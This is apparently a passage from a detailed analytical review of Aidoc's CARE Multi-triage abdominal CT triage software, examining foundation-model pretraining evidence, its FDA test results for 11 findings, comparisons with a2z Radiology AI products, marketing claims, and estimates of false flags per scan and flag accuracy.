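| Detecting brain hemorrhage | Pillar-0 against five other pretrained networks | AUC higher by 0.080 to 0.181 (2.5% of the training scans) | AUC higher by 0.034 to 0.105 (10%) |
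| Outlining 20 organs | Merlin against nnU-Net, a standard method without pretraining | Overlap with the correct outline 4.7% better (10%) | Overlap score worse by about 0.006 (100%) |
| Predicting six chronic diseases within five years | Merlin against the same type of network pretrained on photographs | AUC 4.4% better (10%) | AUC 7% better (100%) |

The first two rows fit the theory. For hemorrhage, Pillar-0 reached an AUC of 0.95 with 2.5% of the training scans (at most about 540), while the next best network needed half the training set. In the organ task, the lead disappeared once labels were plentiful.

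In the last row, by contrast, Merlin's lead grew with more labels. With a tenth of the labels, there were only 9 to 20 positive patients per disease, perhaps too few for either network to learn much. Even so, Merlin did about as well with a tenth of the labels as the other network did with all of them.

Pretraining may add little on an easy task. *CoralBay* (2026) describes a CT foundation model and compares several such models with nnU-Net on progressively smaller training sets. The foundation models had no clear advantage at outlining organs. Organs are large and every patient has them, so a model can learn to outline them from a modest number of labeled scans. A small abscess is a harder target, and a good encoder would probably help more there.

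The hemorrhage experiment also shows that pretraining has to suit the task. Merlin, one of the five competitors, was pretrained on nearly six years of abdominal scans from one hospital and needed 75% of the training scans to reach an AUC of 0.95. A network pretrained on video clips of people doing everyday things needed only 50%, so the abdominal scans were apparently less useful than the video for learning to read head scans. Merlin's architecture may partly explain the difference, but Aidoc's plan to build one model per part of the body looks prudent.

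None of these experiments fully reproduces the conditions of a rare disease. Brain hemorrhage is fairly common, and Pillar-0 had pretrained on 14,348 head scans with their reports, presumably including many hemorrhages. Discarding labels leaves fewer labeled examples but doesn't reduce the number of hemorrhages seen in pretraining. Dying bowel would be scarce in both the labeled examples and the pretraining scans, so I expect the twentyfold saving in labels to be optimistic for the rarest findings on Aidoc's list.

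### New hospitals and confusing scans

Merlin can also classify findings without any fine-tuning, by checking whether a scan's embedding is closer to a phrase such as "no ascites" or to its opposite. Its average F1 score for 30 findings was 0.741 at Stanford and 0.647 on scans from another university hospital. It performed well on conspicuous findings such as aortic aneurysm and less well on subtle ones, including appendicitis and free air, both of which Aidoc sells alerts for. Fine-tuning on labeled scans should help a lot, but general-purpose encoders evidently have the most room to improve on subtle findings.

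Merlin's training scans were also unusually uniform. About 97% were taken in the same contrast phase, and only 0.26% were taken without contrast. CARE Multi-triage is cleared for scans with and without contrast, so the mix of scans used to pretrain CARE matters, but Aidoc hasn't published it.

Pretraining on local scans can make up for having fewer of them. On Stanford's scans, Pillar-0 reached the same AUC of 0.822 whether it had pretrained on the San Francisco scans or on Stanford's own smaller collection. Pretraining on both raised the AUC to 0.849. A hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in Aidoc's data may therefore benefit less from CARE than one would expect from the millions of exams in that data.

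*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two foundation models with three task-specific ones on CT scans of abdominal injuries. It concludes that "confounding pathology" limits the foundation models' specificity, meaning that they tend to raise false alarms when a scan shows some other disease. This is a serious weakness for emergency triage, where many patients without the target finding are ill with something else.

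This result is not direct evidence against CARE, because both foundation models in the comparison, MedCLIP and RadDINO, began as chest X-ray models and read a CT slice by slice. One had no training on the injury scans, and the other kept its encoder frozen. Pretraining on CT works better for such injuries. In *From Volumes to Slices* (2026), networks first trained on unlabeled abdominal scans did better on most measures than networks pretrained on photographs, and adding unlabeled scans from a second source improved them further.

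The newest results continue the gradual improvement. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (November 2026) describes STAT, a method that uses an encoder pretrained on 266,227 public scans. STAT reached an AUC of about 0.88 for 18 findings on 3,039 chest scans, and about 0.83 on scans from a separate dataset. Pillar-0 scored 0.86 and 0.80 on the same two tests. The AUC fell by about 0.05 for STAT on the second dataset and by about 0.065 for Pillar-0, so over a year the scores rose and the drop shrank only slightly.

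*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed peer-reviewed work up to March 2026. It found that the models show promise in transferring to new tasks, but that benchmarks vary, reports omit important details and few researchers test the models under real-world conditions.

### What carries over to CARE

Pretraining likely helped Aidoc. Most of the open experiments support this, and results improved with more pretraining data in Merlin, CoralBay and the abdominal injury study, all of which had far less of it than Aidoc has. A reasonable guess is that pretraining raised accuracy slightly for findings with plenty of labeled scans, such as diverticulitis, and more for findings with few. The bigger benefit is probably that it reduces labeling work, which makes it practical to cover a list of 11 findings.

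The size of the gain is hard to predict because it depends heavily on design details. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced Pillar-0's multiple contrast settings with a single one, its AUC on the Stanford scans fell from 0.822 to 0.776. Using a smaller language model to read the reports lowered the AUC slightly more. Each of these drops was larger than the entire gain from pretraining in the CT-FM experiment. The term "foundation model" therefore only loosely describes how a product was built, and two products that share the label can differ widely in accuracy.

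The published scores also can't be used to rank CARE against the open models. Aidoc reported AUCs of at least 0.97 for all 11 findings, well above the 0.80 to 0.88 typical of the research models. But Aidoc fine-tuned for a short list of findings and had radiologists label its test scans, while Pillar-0's averages cover hundreds of findings and were measured using a frozen encoder and labels that a language model extracted from reports.

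Sharing an encoder could also cause several errors on the same scan if all 11 outputs depend on the same embedding and the encoder represents that scan badly, perhaps because of a metal implant or an unusual scanner setting. Separate networks would be more likely to fail on different scans. How much this matters for CARE depends on how much of the network the findings share.

Aidoc could fairly easily measure what shared training adds by running its tools with and without CARE on the same scans. The aortic dissection tool would be a good candidate, since Aidoc changed how it was trained between the 2022 and 2025 versions. In the 2025 file, the FDA published a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 92.8% for the new version on 509 scans. The file has no accuracy figures for the old version on those scans and compares the two versions only on alert speed.

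## The accuracy test on 1,769 scans, and the tests of rival products

The public accuracy figures for CARE Multi-triage come from one test. Aidoc ran the software on 1,769 stored scans from six clinical sites in the United States and compared its flags with those of three senior radiologists. The results, which the FDA published with its decision, are good for all 11 findings. The test does not fully support two of Aidoc's marketing claims, about false alarms and about being first.

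### How Aidoc ran the test

The test was retrospective, meaning that it used scans doctors had ordered for ordinary care before the study began, so the software's output could not affect any patient. Aidoc also calls the test blinded but does not explain what information it hid or from whom. In tests of this kind, the radiologists who set the correct answers normally do so without seeing the software's output.

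Aidoc assembled a set of 280 scans for each finding. In the appendicitis set, 141 scans showed appendicitis and 139 did not, and the other sets had a similar balance. Eleven sets of 280 would total 3,080 scans, but the test used only 1,769 different scans, so many must have been in more than one set. For example, a scan could count as a positive for appendicitis and a negative for kidney stones.

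The radiologists worked from the images, and Aidoc doesn't mention checking their answers against surgery or later events. Three radiologists can all miss the same early appendicitis, which would be a real weakness in a test of a diagnostic product. It matters less for triage software, which is meant to pick out scans a radiologist would want to open sooner. Aidoc also doesn't describe how it settled disagreements among the three.

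The main goal was an AUC above 0.95 for every finding, and sensitivity and specificity each had to exceed 80%. These two goals probably come from the product's two FDA codes. A rival product from a2z Radiology AI of Boston has the same two codes. Its file, in Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, shows that findings under the code QFM had to reach an AUC above 0.95, while findings under QAS had to exceed 80% on sensitivity and specificity. Aidoc reported all three measures for all 11 findings. The AUC goal is much harder to meet than the 80% goal, which is easy enough that software that missed one appendicitis in eight would pass.

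Aidoc kept the test scans away from its developers and says they were "distinct in time or center" from the training scans. Under that wording, a scan from a hospital that had supplied training data could still qualify if it came from a different period. Some of the test scans may therefore have come from scanners and patient populations already in the training data, and accuracy could be lower at a hospital new to the model.

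### Results for the 11 findings

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each figure is given the number of scans. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 98.6% (95.1–99.8) | 98.5% (94.7–99.8) | 2 of 146 | 2 of 134 |
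| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | 0.992 (0.985–0.997) | 95.0% (89.9–98.0) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4) | 7 of 139 | 6 of 141 |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 (0.986–1.000) | 97.9% (93.9–99.6) | 97.8% (93.8–99.6) | 3 of 141 | 3 of 139 |
| Intestinal ischemia and/or pneumatosis | 0.988 (0.975–0.997) | 96.6% (92.2–98.9) | 96.3% (91.5–98.8) | 5 of 146 | 5 of 134 |
| Obstructive renal stone | 0.986 (0.973–0.995) | 94.0% (88.9–97.2) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2) | 9 of 150 | 4 of 130 |
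| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 (0.952–0.991) | 95.5% (90.9–98.2) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7) | 7 of 154 | 5 of 126 |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 (0.991–1.000) | 97.9% (94.1–99.6) | 99.3% (95.9–100) | 3 of 145 | 1 of 135 |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 (0.999–1.000) | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 1 of 140 | 2 of 140 |
| Liver injury | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 2 of 140 | 2 of 140 |
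| Kidney injury | 0.998 (0.995–1.000) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 2 of 140 | 1 of 140 |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 (0.976–0.998) | 96.5% (92.0–98.9) | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) | 5 of 143 | 5 of 137 |

Across the 11 sets, the software missed 46 of 1,584 positives and raised 36 false alarms on 1,496 negatives. It did best on injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, where it separated positives from negatives almost perfectly. Aidoc doesn't report how severe those injuries were. A small tear is easier to miss than a shattered spleen, so a set with many severe injuries would produce better figures than a hospital should expect.

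Sensitivity was lowest for obstructive renal stone. A stone only 3 or 4 mm wide can block the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder. About 65% of the scans in this set had slices 2.5 to 5 mm thick, which can blur a small stone into the tissue around it. The software also has to distinguish a stone that blocks urine from the many harmless ones in people's kidneys.

Abscess had the lowest specificity. Some false alarms are understandable, because an abscess can look much like a fluid-filled loop of bowel or the fluid that often collects after surgery, and radiologists also find them hard to tell apart.

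Small bowel obstruction has respectable sensitivity and specificity, but its AUC of 0.974 is the lowest of the 11, and the lower end of the confidence interval only just clears the goal of 0.95. The 154 positive and 126 negative scans form 19,404 pairs of one positive and one negative, so this AUC means that the software ranked about 500 pairs wrongly. Aidoc's published results at four other thresholds imply that the 147 obstructions the software flagged account for at most 33 of those pairs, so the seven it missed must account for the rest. On average, the software scored those seven scans about as low as a typical scan with no obstruction.

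The seven missed scans therefore scored well below the threshold. Lowering it far enough to catch them would produce many false alarms, and the most sensitive of the four extra settings catches one obstruction fewer than the default does. For abscesses, however, the most sensitive setting finds 138 of the 139 cases instead of 132, with 12 more false alarms, a trade-off some hospitals would gladly accept.

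The ranking of findings is rough. The intervals for renal stones (88.9% to 97.2%) and diverticulitis (95.1% to 99.8%) overlap, and a few more or fewer scans would reorder the middle of the table. It is safer to conclude that sensitivity for every finding is probably about 90% or better on scans like these.

The sensitivity for intestinal ischemia needs careful interpretation, because an hour's delay matters more for dying bowel than for almost any other finding on the list. Aidoc tested "intestinal ischemia and/or pneumatosis" as one finding and did not break down the 146 positives. Pneumatosis, gas in the bowel wall, is often visible once you look for it but tends to appear late. Early ischemia may show only as a blocked vessel or a stretch of bowel that takes up too little contrast. If most of the positives had visible gas, the 96.6% sensitivity is little evidence of how well the tool detects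 early cases, in which a faster reading could save the most bowel.

### What the scan sets leave out

About half the scans in each set were positive, so the test doesn't show how often a flag would be correct in a hospital. Aidoc wrote that it assessed the positive predictive value but left the result out of the public summary. It did publish that value in the FDA file on the aortic dissection tool, where it was 24.7%, or about three false alarms for every correct flag, even though sensitivity and specificity were both close to 93%.

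Specificity also depends on what else is wrong with the patients who don't have the finding. An inflamed colon next to the appendix is more likely to be mistaken for appendicitis than a healthy abdomen is. Aidoc says its negative scans included normal ones and ones showing inflammation, cancer, heart and vascular disease, injuries and chronic illness, but it doesn't give the proportions. If a third of the negatives were normal, specificity could well be lower in an emergency department than in the test, because most people scanned there have something wrong with them.

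The positive and negative groups also differed by sex. Men made up about three quarters of the patients with a kidney injury but only about two fifths of those without one, and 63% of the patients with an obstructive stone but 40% of the others. These differences reflect who gets injured and who gets stones, and they probably had little effect on the results. However, the software's false-alarm rate for kidney injury in men can be estimated from only 54 men, and Aidoc did not publish accuracy by sex, age, scanner brand or use of contrast. The mix of scanners was reasonably even, with GE supplying 33% to 40% of the scans for each finding and three other manufacturers the rest.

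The biggest gap is the lack of results for the scan as a whole. In use, all 11 parts of the software examine the same scan, but Aidoc reported each finding only on its own set of 280 scans. If the software correctly flags appendicitis on a scan but also wrongly flags an abscess, the scan counts as a complete success in the appendicitis results. The false flag counts only if the scan is also in the abscess set. Aidoc did not report how many scans received at least one false flag, or how many patients with an urgent finding received no flag. Those two numbers would be more useful to a radiologist than the 11 separate results.

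No radiologist used the software in the test, so the test can't show whether radiologists would open flagged scans sooner or trust the flags. The only time Aidoc measured was the time to notification, which averaged 45 seconds (95% interval 43.4 to 46.5), compared with 10.7 seconds for the aortic dissection tool. The new tool's times also varied more, with the middle half spanning about 25 seconds, compared with less than half a second for the older tool.

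### The five settings

Aidoc calls the default setting "balanced". For each finding, it also tested four other operating points, numbered from 1, the most sensitive, to 4, the most specific. It traded sensitivity against specificity only as long as the lower end of the confidence interval for each stayed at 80% or above. Aidoc's results, averaged over the 11 findings, are as follows.

| Setting | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity | Missed per 1,000 scans with a finding | False alarms per 1,000 scans without it |
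|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 (most sensitive) | 98.5% | 92.8% | 15 | 72 |
| Point 2 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 29 | 33 |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 29 | 24 |
| Point 3 | 95.1% | 98.5% | 49 | 15 |
| Point 4 (most specific) | 92.1% | 99.7% | 79 | 3 |

Moving from the default to point 1 roughly halves the misses and triples the false alarms, while moving to point 4 removes nearly all the false alarms and almost triples the misses.

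In its January announcement, Aidoc put average sensitivity at 97% and average specificity at 98%, and added that they went "up to" 98.5% and 99.7%. The table shows that the two higher figures are also averages, but at opposite ends of the software's range of settings, so no hospital can have both at once. Mean sensitivity reaches 98.5% at point 1, where mean specificity falls to 92.8%, and mean specificity reaches 99.7% at point 4, where mean sensitivity falls to 92.1%. Most readers would take 98.5% to be the highest sensitivity for any of the 11 findings, but spleen injury reached 99.3% at the default setting.

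Aidoc (2025) presented the same numbers more clearly two months earlier, when it announced that it had filed for clearance. It labelled them "at maximum sensitivity" and "at maximum specificity" and explained in a footnote that they were means across findings. By January, the labels were gone. The main figures, 97% and 98%, both come from the default setting and summarize it fairly, but they cover only the 11 new findings. Aidoc's aortic dissection tool, sold in the same workflow, did less well in its own test, and Innolitics lists a separate test for the free gas tool.

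A hospital that wanted different settings would do better to choose them separately for each finding, because the averages hide large differences. For abscess, point 4 looks better than the default, since it misses one more abscess but avoids four of the six false alarms. For intestinal ischemia, point 4 would be a poor choice, because misses rise from 5 to 15 of 146 while false alarms fall only from 5 to 1. The default's position relative to the numbered points also varies. It lies between points 1 and 2 for diverticulitis and between points 3 and 4 for abscess, and it is more sensitive than all four for small bowel obstruction.

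Aidoc does not say which scans it used to choose the thresholds. If it used the test scans, the measured accuracy would be slightly too high, because thresholds chosen to suit one set of 280 scans suit a new set slightly less well.

### Does the software raise ten times fewer false alarms?

The January announcement claims that the software raises about a tenth as many false alarms as "best-in-class, single-condition solutions". This would matter a great deal if it were true. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, argued in the 2025 release that accuracy good enough for one finding is not good enough for many. He is right, because every added finding is another chance for a false alarm on the same scan.

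Aidoc has not published the comparison behind the claim. On its product page, Aidoc presents the reduction as a result of the test on 1,769 scans and compares the tool with "prior generation point solutions" instead of the best available ones. An older product can be far from the best. Aidoc's later announcement of European marketing approval repeats the January wording. Its only source for performance is the FDA file, which contains no test of any other product on the same scans. Trade journalists nevertheless reported the claim as a test result. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears AI triage tool that can detect 14 acute conditions*, the tool produced far fewer false alarms than older ones "in FDA-reviewed testing".

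The nearest comparison in the public record is the aortic dissection tool, which had a specificity of 92.8% and so raised false alarms on 7.2% of scans without a dissection. CARE Multi-triage averages 2.4% at its default setting, a third of that rate. For a tenfold reduction, the older tools would have to raise false alarms on about 24% of negative scans, a specificity of 76%. Software with that specificity would not be best in class, since it would miss the 80% goal that Aidoc's own products had to meet.

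The claim is better supported when one compares products at equal sensitivity, which is arguably the fairer method. At point 4, CARE Multi-triage has a mean sensitivity of 92.1%, close to the dissection tool's 92.7%, and its false alarm rate of 0.3% is more than 20 times lower than that tool's. If both tools run at their most specific settings, the difference is about sevenfold. The choice of settings alone can therefore move the ratio from three to over 20, a range that includes ten. These comparisons also set aortic dissection against 11 other conditions, in different patients, and a dissection may be harder than a broken pelvis to distinguish from conditions that look similar.

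A better check is a tool for just one of the same findings, such as the appendicitis tool from the Taiwanese company Ever Fortune.AI. The FDA cleared it in April 2026, so Aidoc could not have had the cleared product in mind in January. According to Innolitics' *EFAI ERSUITE CT APPENDICITIS ASSESSMENT SYSTEM (APPEN-CT-100)*, it had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 93.2% on 300 scans with contrast, for which three radiologists set the correct answers. Its false alarm rate was therefore 6.8%. Aidoc's rate for appendicitis was 2.2% at the default setting, again about a third as high, and its sensitivity was also higher.

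At point 4, Aidoc's software raised no false alarms on 139 scans without appendicitis and found 96.5% of the cases. This is the best support I could construct for the claim from the public files, but 139 scans are too few to settle it. The confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends up to 2.6%, which would be only about two and a half times lower than the rival's rate.

A threefold reduction in false alarms at the default setting is therefore well supported as a rough estimate. The reduction may be tenfold at the strictest setting, but a hospital using that setting would give up the 97% sensitivity that Aidoc advertises alongside the tenfold claim. Aidoc could test the claim by running both kinds of software on the same scans and publishing the false alarms at equal sensitivity.

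### How a2z's software did on the same findings

The most similar products come from a2z Radiology AI. The FDA cleared its first, a2z-Unified-Triage, on 24 November 2025 for seven findings. Two more followed in 2026. Imaging Technology News reported on a2z-Abdo-Triage, for ten findings, in September (*a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio*, 2026) and on a2z-Omni-Triage, for nine, in November (*a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage*, 2026).

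Between them, the three devices cover nine of the 11 findings in Aidoc's clearance:

| a2z product | Findings it shares with CARE Multi-triage | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| a2z-Unified-Triage (7) | Diverticulitis, small bowel obstruction | Inflamed gallbladder, pancreatitis, unruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm, free air, swollen kidney |
| a2z-Abdo-Triage (10) | Appendicitis, abscess, obstructing stone, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney | Swollen ureter, bleeding behind the abdominal cavity, large volume of abdominal fluid, blood or complex fluid in the abdomen |
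| a2z-Omni-Triage (9) | Pelvic fracture, as two separate findings | Collapsed lung, two kinds of fluid around the lung, bowel perforation, moderately or severely swollen kidney, large aortic aneurysm, soft tissue abscess |

Only intestinal ischemia and large bowel obstruction are missing. The total of 26 findings that a2z advertises is slightly too high because it counts a swollen kidney and an aortic aneurysm twice each, under different definitions. The announcements of the two newer products, also covered in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) and *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026), included no accuracy figures. That leaves only diverticulitis and small bowel obstruction to compare directly.

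For its test, a2z collected 678 scans from 12 sites in five states, dropped three that failed quality control while the software was running, and tested the remaining 675 for all seven findings. Two radiologists judged each scan, and a third decided when they disagreed. Each finding was present in 11% to 17% of the scans, which is closer to the rate in hospitals than the 50% in Aidoc's test, but still far from it.

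Both companies tested several thresholds, so one can compare their products at settings with similar sensitivity:

| Finding | a2z: sensitivity / specificity | Nearest Aidoc setting: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Small bowel obstruction | 94.9% / 91.7% | Point 1: 94.8% / 96.8% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 91.9% / 96.0% | Point 2: 92.9% / 97.6% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 88.9% / 98.1% | Point 4: 87.7% / 100% |
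| Diverticulitis | 98.7% / 89.3% | Default: 98.6% / 98.5% |
| Diverticulitis | 97.4% / 96.8% | Point 2: 97.3% / 99.3% |
| Diverticulitis | 94.7% / 98.7% | Point 4: 96.6% / 100% |

Aidoc's software has higher specificity than a2z's in every row, and its sensitivity is within two percentage points of a2z's. In the first two pairs for each finding, it raised about half as many false alarms for small bowel obstruction and between a quarter and a seventh as many for diverticulitis. In the third pair it raised none. The diverticulitis ratios are imprecise because Aidoc's software raised only two false alarms in one pair and one in the other.

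The a2z test was probably also harder. Its 675 scans contained 636 positive findings, so most of the scans without diverticulitis showed some other acute problem, such as pancreatitis or a blocked bowel. Those are the scans most likely to cause a false alarm. Aidoc's negative scans also included sick patients, but in unknown proportions, so some of its lead may come from an easier test set. Aidoc's software seems at least as accurate as a2z's on these two findings, and perhaps clearly better.

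Both companies' software was less accurate on urinary tract findings. The lowest AUC that a2z reported was 0.976, for hydronephrosis, swelling of a kidney that often accompanies a blocking stone. At the one setting a2z published, its software missed about one in ten cases. Mild swelling is a matter of judgment even for radiologists, which may be why a2z's November device flags only moderate or severe cases.

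The products differ little in speed. The a2z software took 58 seconds on average and returned 95% of its results within about 90 seconds. More importantly, a2z-Unified-Triage has an authorized predetermined change control plan, unlike CARE Multi-triage, so a2z's published accuracy may go out of date sooner than Aidoc's.

### Which company was first?

Both companies claim to be first. In November 2025, a2z Radiology AI (2025) announced the "First Multi-Condition Triage for Abdomen-Pelvis CT", and the FDA cleared its product six weeks before Aidoc's. In January 2026, Aidoc called its product the industry's first "comprehensive" AI triage solution. Whether that is true depends on how many findings a product must flag to be comprehensive, and the word has no regulatory definition.

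Software that flags several findings on one CT scan is older than Aidoc's and a2z's products. In its FDA filing, a2z named as its predicate a tool from the Australian company Annalise-AI that flags four kinds of bleeding inside the skull. That tool's file number dates from 2022. Aidoc and a2z extended the idea to the abdomen and to longer lists of findings.

The evidence better supports Aidoc's more specific claim, that this was the first clearance of ten or more acute findings running on a single foundation model. a2z's earlier product covered seven findings, and its filing describes the algorithms only as deep learning neural networks. The next abdominal CT clearance of this size seems to have been a2z-Abdo-Triage, with ten findings, about eight months later.

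## Calculating false alarms per scan and per true case

Aidoc did not publish how many scans would draw at least one false flag, or what share of flags would be correct in a hospital. The test results in the FDA file are detailed enough to estimate both, though these estimates are not measurements of the software in use.

### Eleven chances for a false alarm

Take a scan that shows none of the 11 findings, a "clean" scan for short. At the default setting, the appendicitis part of the software has a 97.8% chance of leaving it unflagged, the abscess part 95.7%, and so on. Suppose the errors are independent, meaning that a false flag for one finding makes a false flag for another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 11 parts stay quiet is then the product of the 11 specificities:

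0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × 0.963 × 0.969 × 0.960 × 0.993 × 0.986 × 0.986 × 0.993 × 0.964 ≈ 0.76

About 24% of clean scans would therefore get at least one false flag, although each part of the tool wrongly flags an average of 2.4% of its negative scans. Aidoc had 126 to 141 negative scans per finding, so sampling error alone gives the 24% estimate a plausible range of roughly 17% to 30%.

Aidoc's goal for each finding, a specificity above 80%, is far too low to control false alarms per scan. Checking for eleven findings at exactly 80% specificity each would flag 91% of clean scans. To keep that to 5%, each finding would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

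Eleven separate tools with typical specificity would falsely flag more clean scans than Aidoc's product. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, FDA scientists averaged the published specificities of 12 cleared tools for brain hemorrhage and got 93.4%. Eleven tools at that level would together flag about 53% of clean scans.

### What happens if the errors are not independent

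Errors on the same scan are probably related. *Astra* (2026), which describes a model that writes CT reports, maps 30 abdominal diseases and finds that they often appear together on one scan. If a patient has fluid and swelling around several organs, several parts of the software could misread the scan. If the 11 parts share an encoder, that could also make their errors related.

Between 4.3% and 26.6% of clean scans would get at least one false flag, however the errors are related. The figure would be 4.3% if every false flag fell on scans that already had a false abscess flag, because abscess has the highest false alarm rate of any single finding. If no two false flags fell on the same scan, the rates would add up to 26.6%.

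| Setting | Clean scans with a false flag, if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 (most sensitive) | 56% | 12.8% | 79.0% |
| Point 2 | 31% | 9.9% | 36.6% |
| Default | 24% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Point 3 | 16% | 7.8% | 16.6% |
| Point 4 (most specific) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the default setting, the independent estimate is already close to the maximum, so related errors could lower it a lot but hardly raise it. In every case there are about 266 false flags per 1,000 clean scans, but the number of scans they are spread over changes. This matters for the worklist because a scan with three false flags moves ahead of the others only once.

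The figure for point 4 may be too low. At that setting, the software raised no false alarms for seven of the 11 findings, and the calculation treats their false alarm rates as zero. With about 140 negative scans per finding, a true rate of 1% or 2% could also have produced no false alarms.

### Why a hospital's rate may differ

The limits above apply only if the software's specificities are the same in the hospital as in the test. Many emergency scans probably show little that the software could mistake for an abscess, which would make them easier than Aidoc's negatives, some of which contained cancer, injuries or inflammation. *Radiological findings on computed tomography examinations of adult patients* (Soares, Tessele and colleagues, 2025) found nothing abnormal in about 41% of the scans of 331 emergency patients at a Brazilian hospital. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*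 followed emergency patients with acute abdominal pain and found that the most common final diagnosis was nonspecific pain, at 37%.

Other patients in that group had conditions that could cause false flags. Gallbladder disease accounted for 10.5% of diagnoses and acute pancreatitis for 3.2%, and CARE Multi-triage does not check for either. A department with many such patients could see more false flags than occurred in the test.

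Hospitals that buy the whole workflow also run more than 11 tests per scan. The aortic dissection tool alone, at the 92.8% specificity Innolitics lists, raises the estimate from 24% to 29%, and the free gas and aneurysm tools would raise it further. A scan that covers the chest can also go through the software in Aidoc's second FDA file of 2026, which looks for four findings. Innolitics lists specificities of 97.2% and 99.3% for two of them, which bring the estimate to about 32%.

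The same multiplication gives a similar result for a2z's first product, which flags only seven findings. About 29% of scans with none of the seven would get a false flag, based on the "balanced" specificities in Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) and, for a swollen kidney, the only published specificity. Since a2z tested all seven on the same 675 scans, it could count the falsely flagged scans directly instead of estimating them.

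### How many flags are correct

If 50 of 1,000 scans show appendicitis, a prevalence of 5%, the software at its default setting would flag 49 of them, along with about 20 of the other 950. Roughly 70% of its appendicitis flags would be correct. Intestinal ischemia is much rarer. If it appears on 0.5% of scans, then 10,000 scans would include 50 cases. The software would flag 48 of them, along with about 370 scans that don't show ischemia. Only 12% of those flags would be correct, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity for ischemia are both above 96%.

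Those two prevalences are illustrative, and published ones are higher for appendicitis. *a2z-1 for Multi-Disease Detection in Abdomen-Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier a2z model on 5,444 scans from two US health systems. According to the radiology reports, 418 scans showed appendicitis (7.7%) and 305 showed small bowel obstruction (5.6%). The paper does not explain its sampling, and about 5% of the scans came from patients under 18, so the appendicitis figure may be a little high for adults. A small series, *The Stranded Stone*, found appendicitis on 12.7% of 267 abdominal scans, but it included children, and teenagers made up a large share of the cases.

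| Finding | Prevalence | Where the prevalence comes from | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 7.7% | Scans in Rajpurkar and colleagues | 79% |
| Appendicitis | 9.8% | Patients in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* | 83% |
| Diverticulitis | 4.7% | The same patients | 77% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 5.6% | Scans in Rajpurkar and colleagues | 59% |
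| Obstructive renal stone | 4.0% | Patients in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* | 56% |
| Obstructive renal stone | 12.2% | Abdominal scans in Soares and colleagues | 81% |
| Intestinal ischemia | 0.5% | Assumed | 12% |

The populations don't match exactly, because not every patient with abdominal pain gets a CT and the Brazilian figure covers all urinary tract blockages, not only stones. Still, most flags for the common findings would probably be correct, a much higher share than the 24.7% Aidoc reported for its aortic dissection tool.

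The estimate for ischemia is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the tool's specificity for ischemia runs from 91.5% to 98.8%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, between 5% and 29% of the flags could therefore be correct, so most ischemia alerts would be false even at the upper end of that range.

A hospital also affects these numbers by choosing which scans to send to the software. Of the patients whose abdominal scans Blankemeier and colleagues collected at Stanford, 37% were inpatients, 35% were emergency patients and 16% were outpatients, with most of the rest under observation. If 7.7% of a hospital's emergency scans showed appendicitis and almost none of its other scans did, sending all scans in that mix instead of only emergency scans would lower the prevalence to 2.7%. The share of appendicitis flags that were correct would fall from 79% to 56%.

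### Does a flagged scan "most likely" belong at the top?

Aidoc tells hospitals that the software's high specificity means a case that moves to the top of the list "most likely belongs there". For a radiologist, the relevant figure is the share of flagged scans that show at least one of the 11 findings.

If errors are independent, the software at its default setting flags about 97% of scans that have a finding and 24% of those that don't. Most flags are then correct only if at least a fifth of all scans show one of the 11 findings. The prevalences above for appendicitis, small bowel obstruction, diverticulitis and stones add up to about 22% (using the lower figure where there are two), before allowing for patients who have more than one. Aidoc's statement is therefore probably true in an emergency department, but not by much, and probably false for a worklist full of routine outpatient scans.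 It would be true almost anywhere if the errors cluster heavily on the same scans, or at point 4, where a prevalence of 4% would be enough.

This way of counting slightly understates the software's benefit, because some false flags fall on patients who do need an early reading. Rajpurkar and colleagues reviewed their model's confident false alarms. In one, the model had reported colitis, an inflamed colon, in a patient with diverticulitis. In another, it had reported pancreatitis where the radiologist had called the pancreas unremarkable, and a second look showed that the model was right. The FDA scientists saw the same effect in a simulation of four tools and nine diseases. Patients with one disease that no tool was designed to detect waited slightly less, because two error-prone tools often flagged their scans by mistake.

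### A warning from hospital scans

The work by Rajpurkar and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that test specificities carry over unchanged. They chose a threshold at which 80% of the model's "likely" labels should be correct, and the model then detected only 203 of the 418 appendicitis cases (49%) and 224 of the 305 small bowel obstructions (73%). By the calculation above, almost the same share of Aidoc's appendicitis flags would be correct, but its software would detect 98% of cases.

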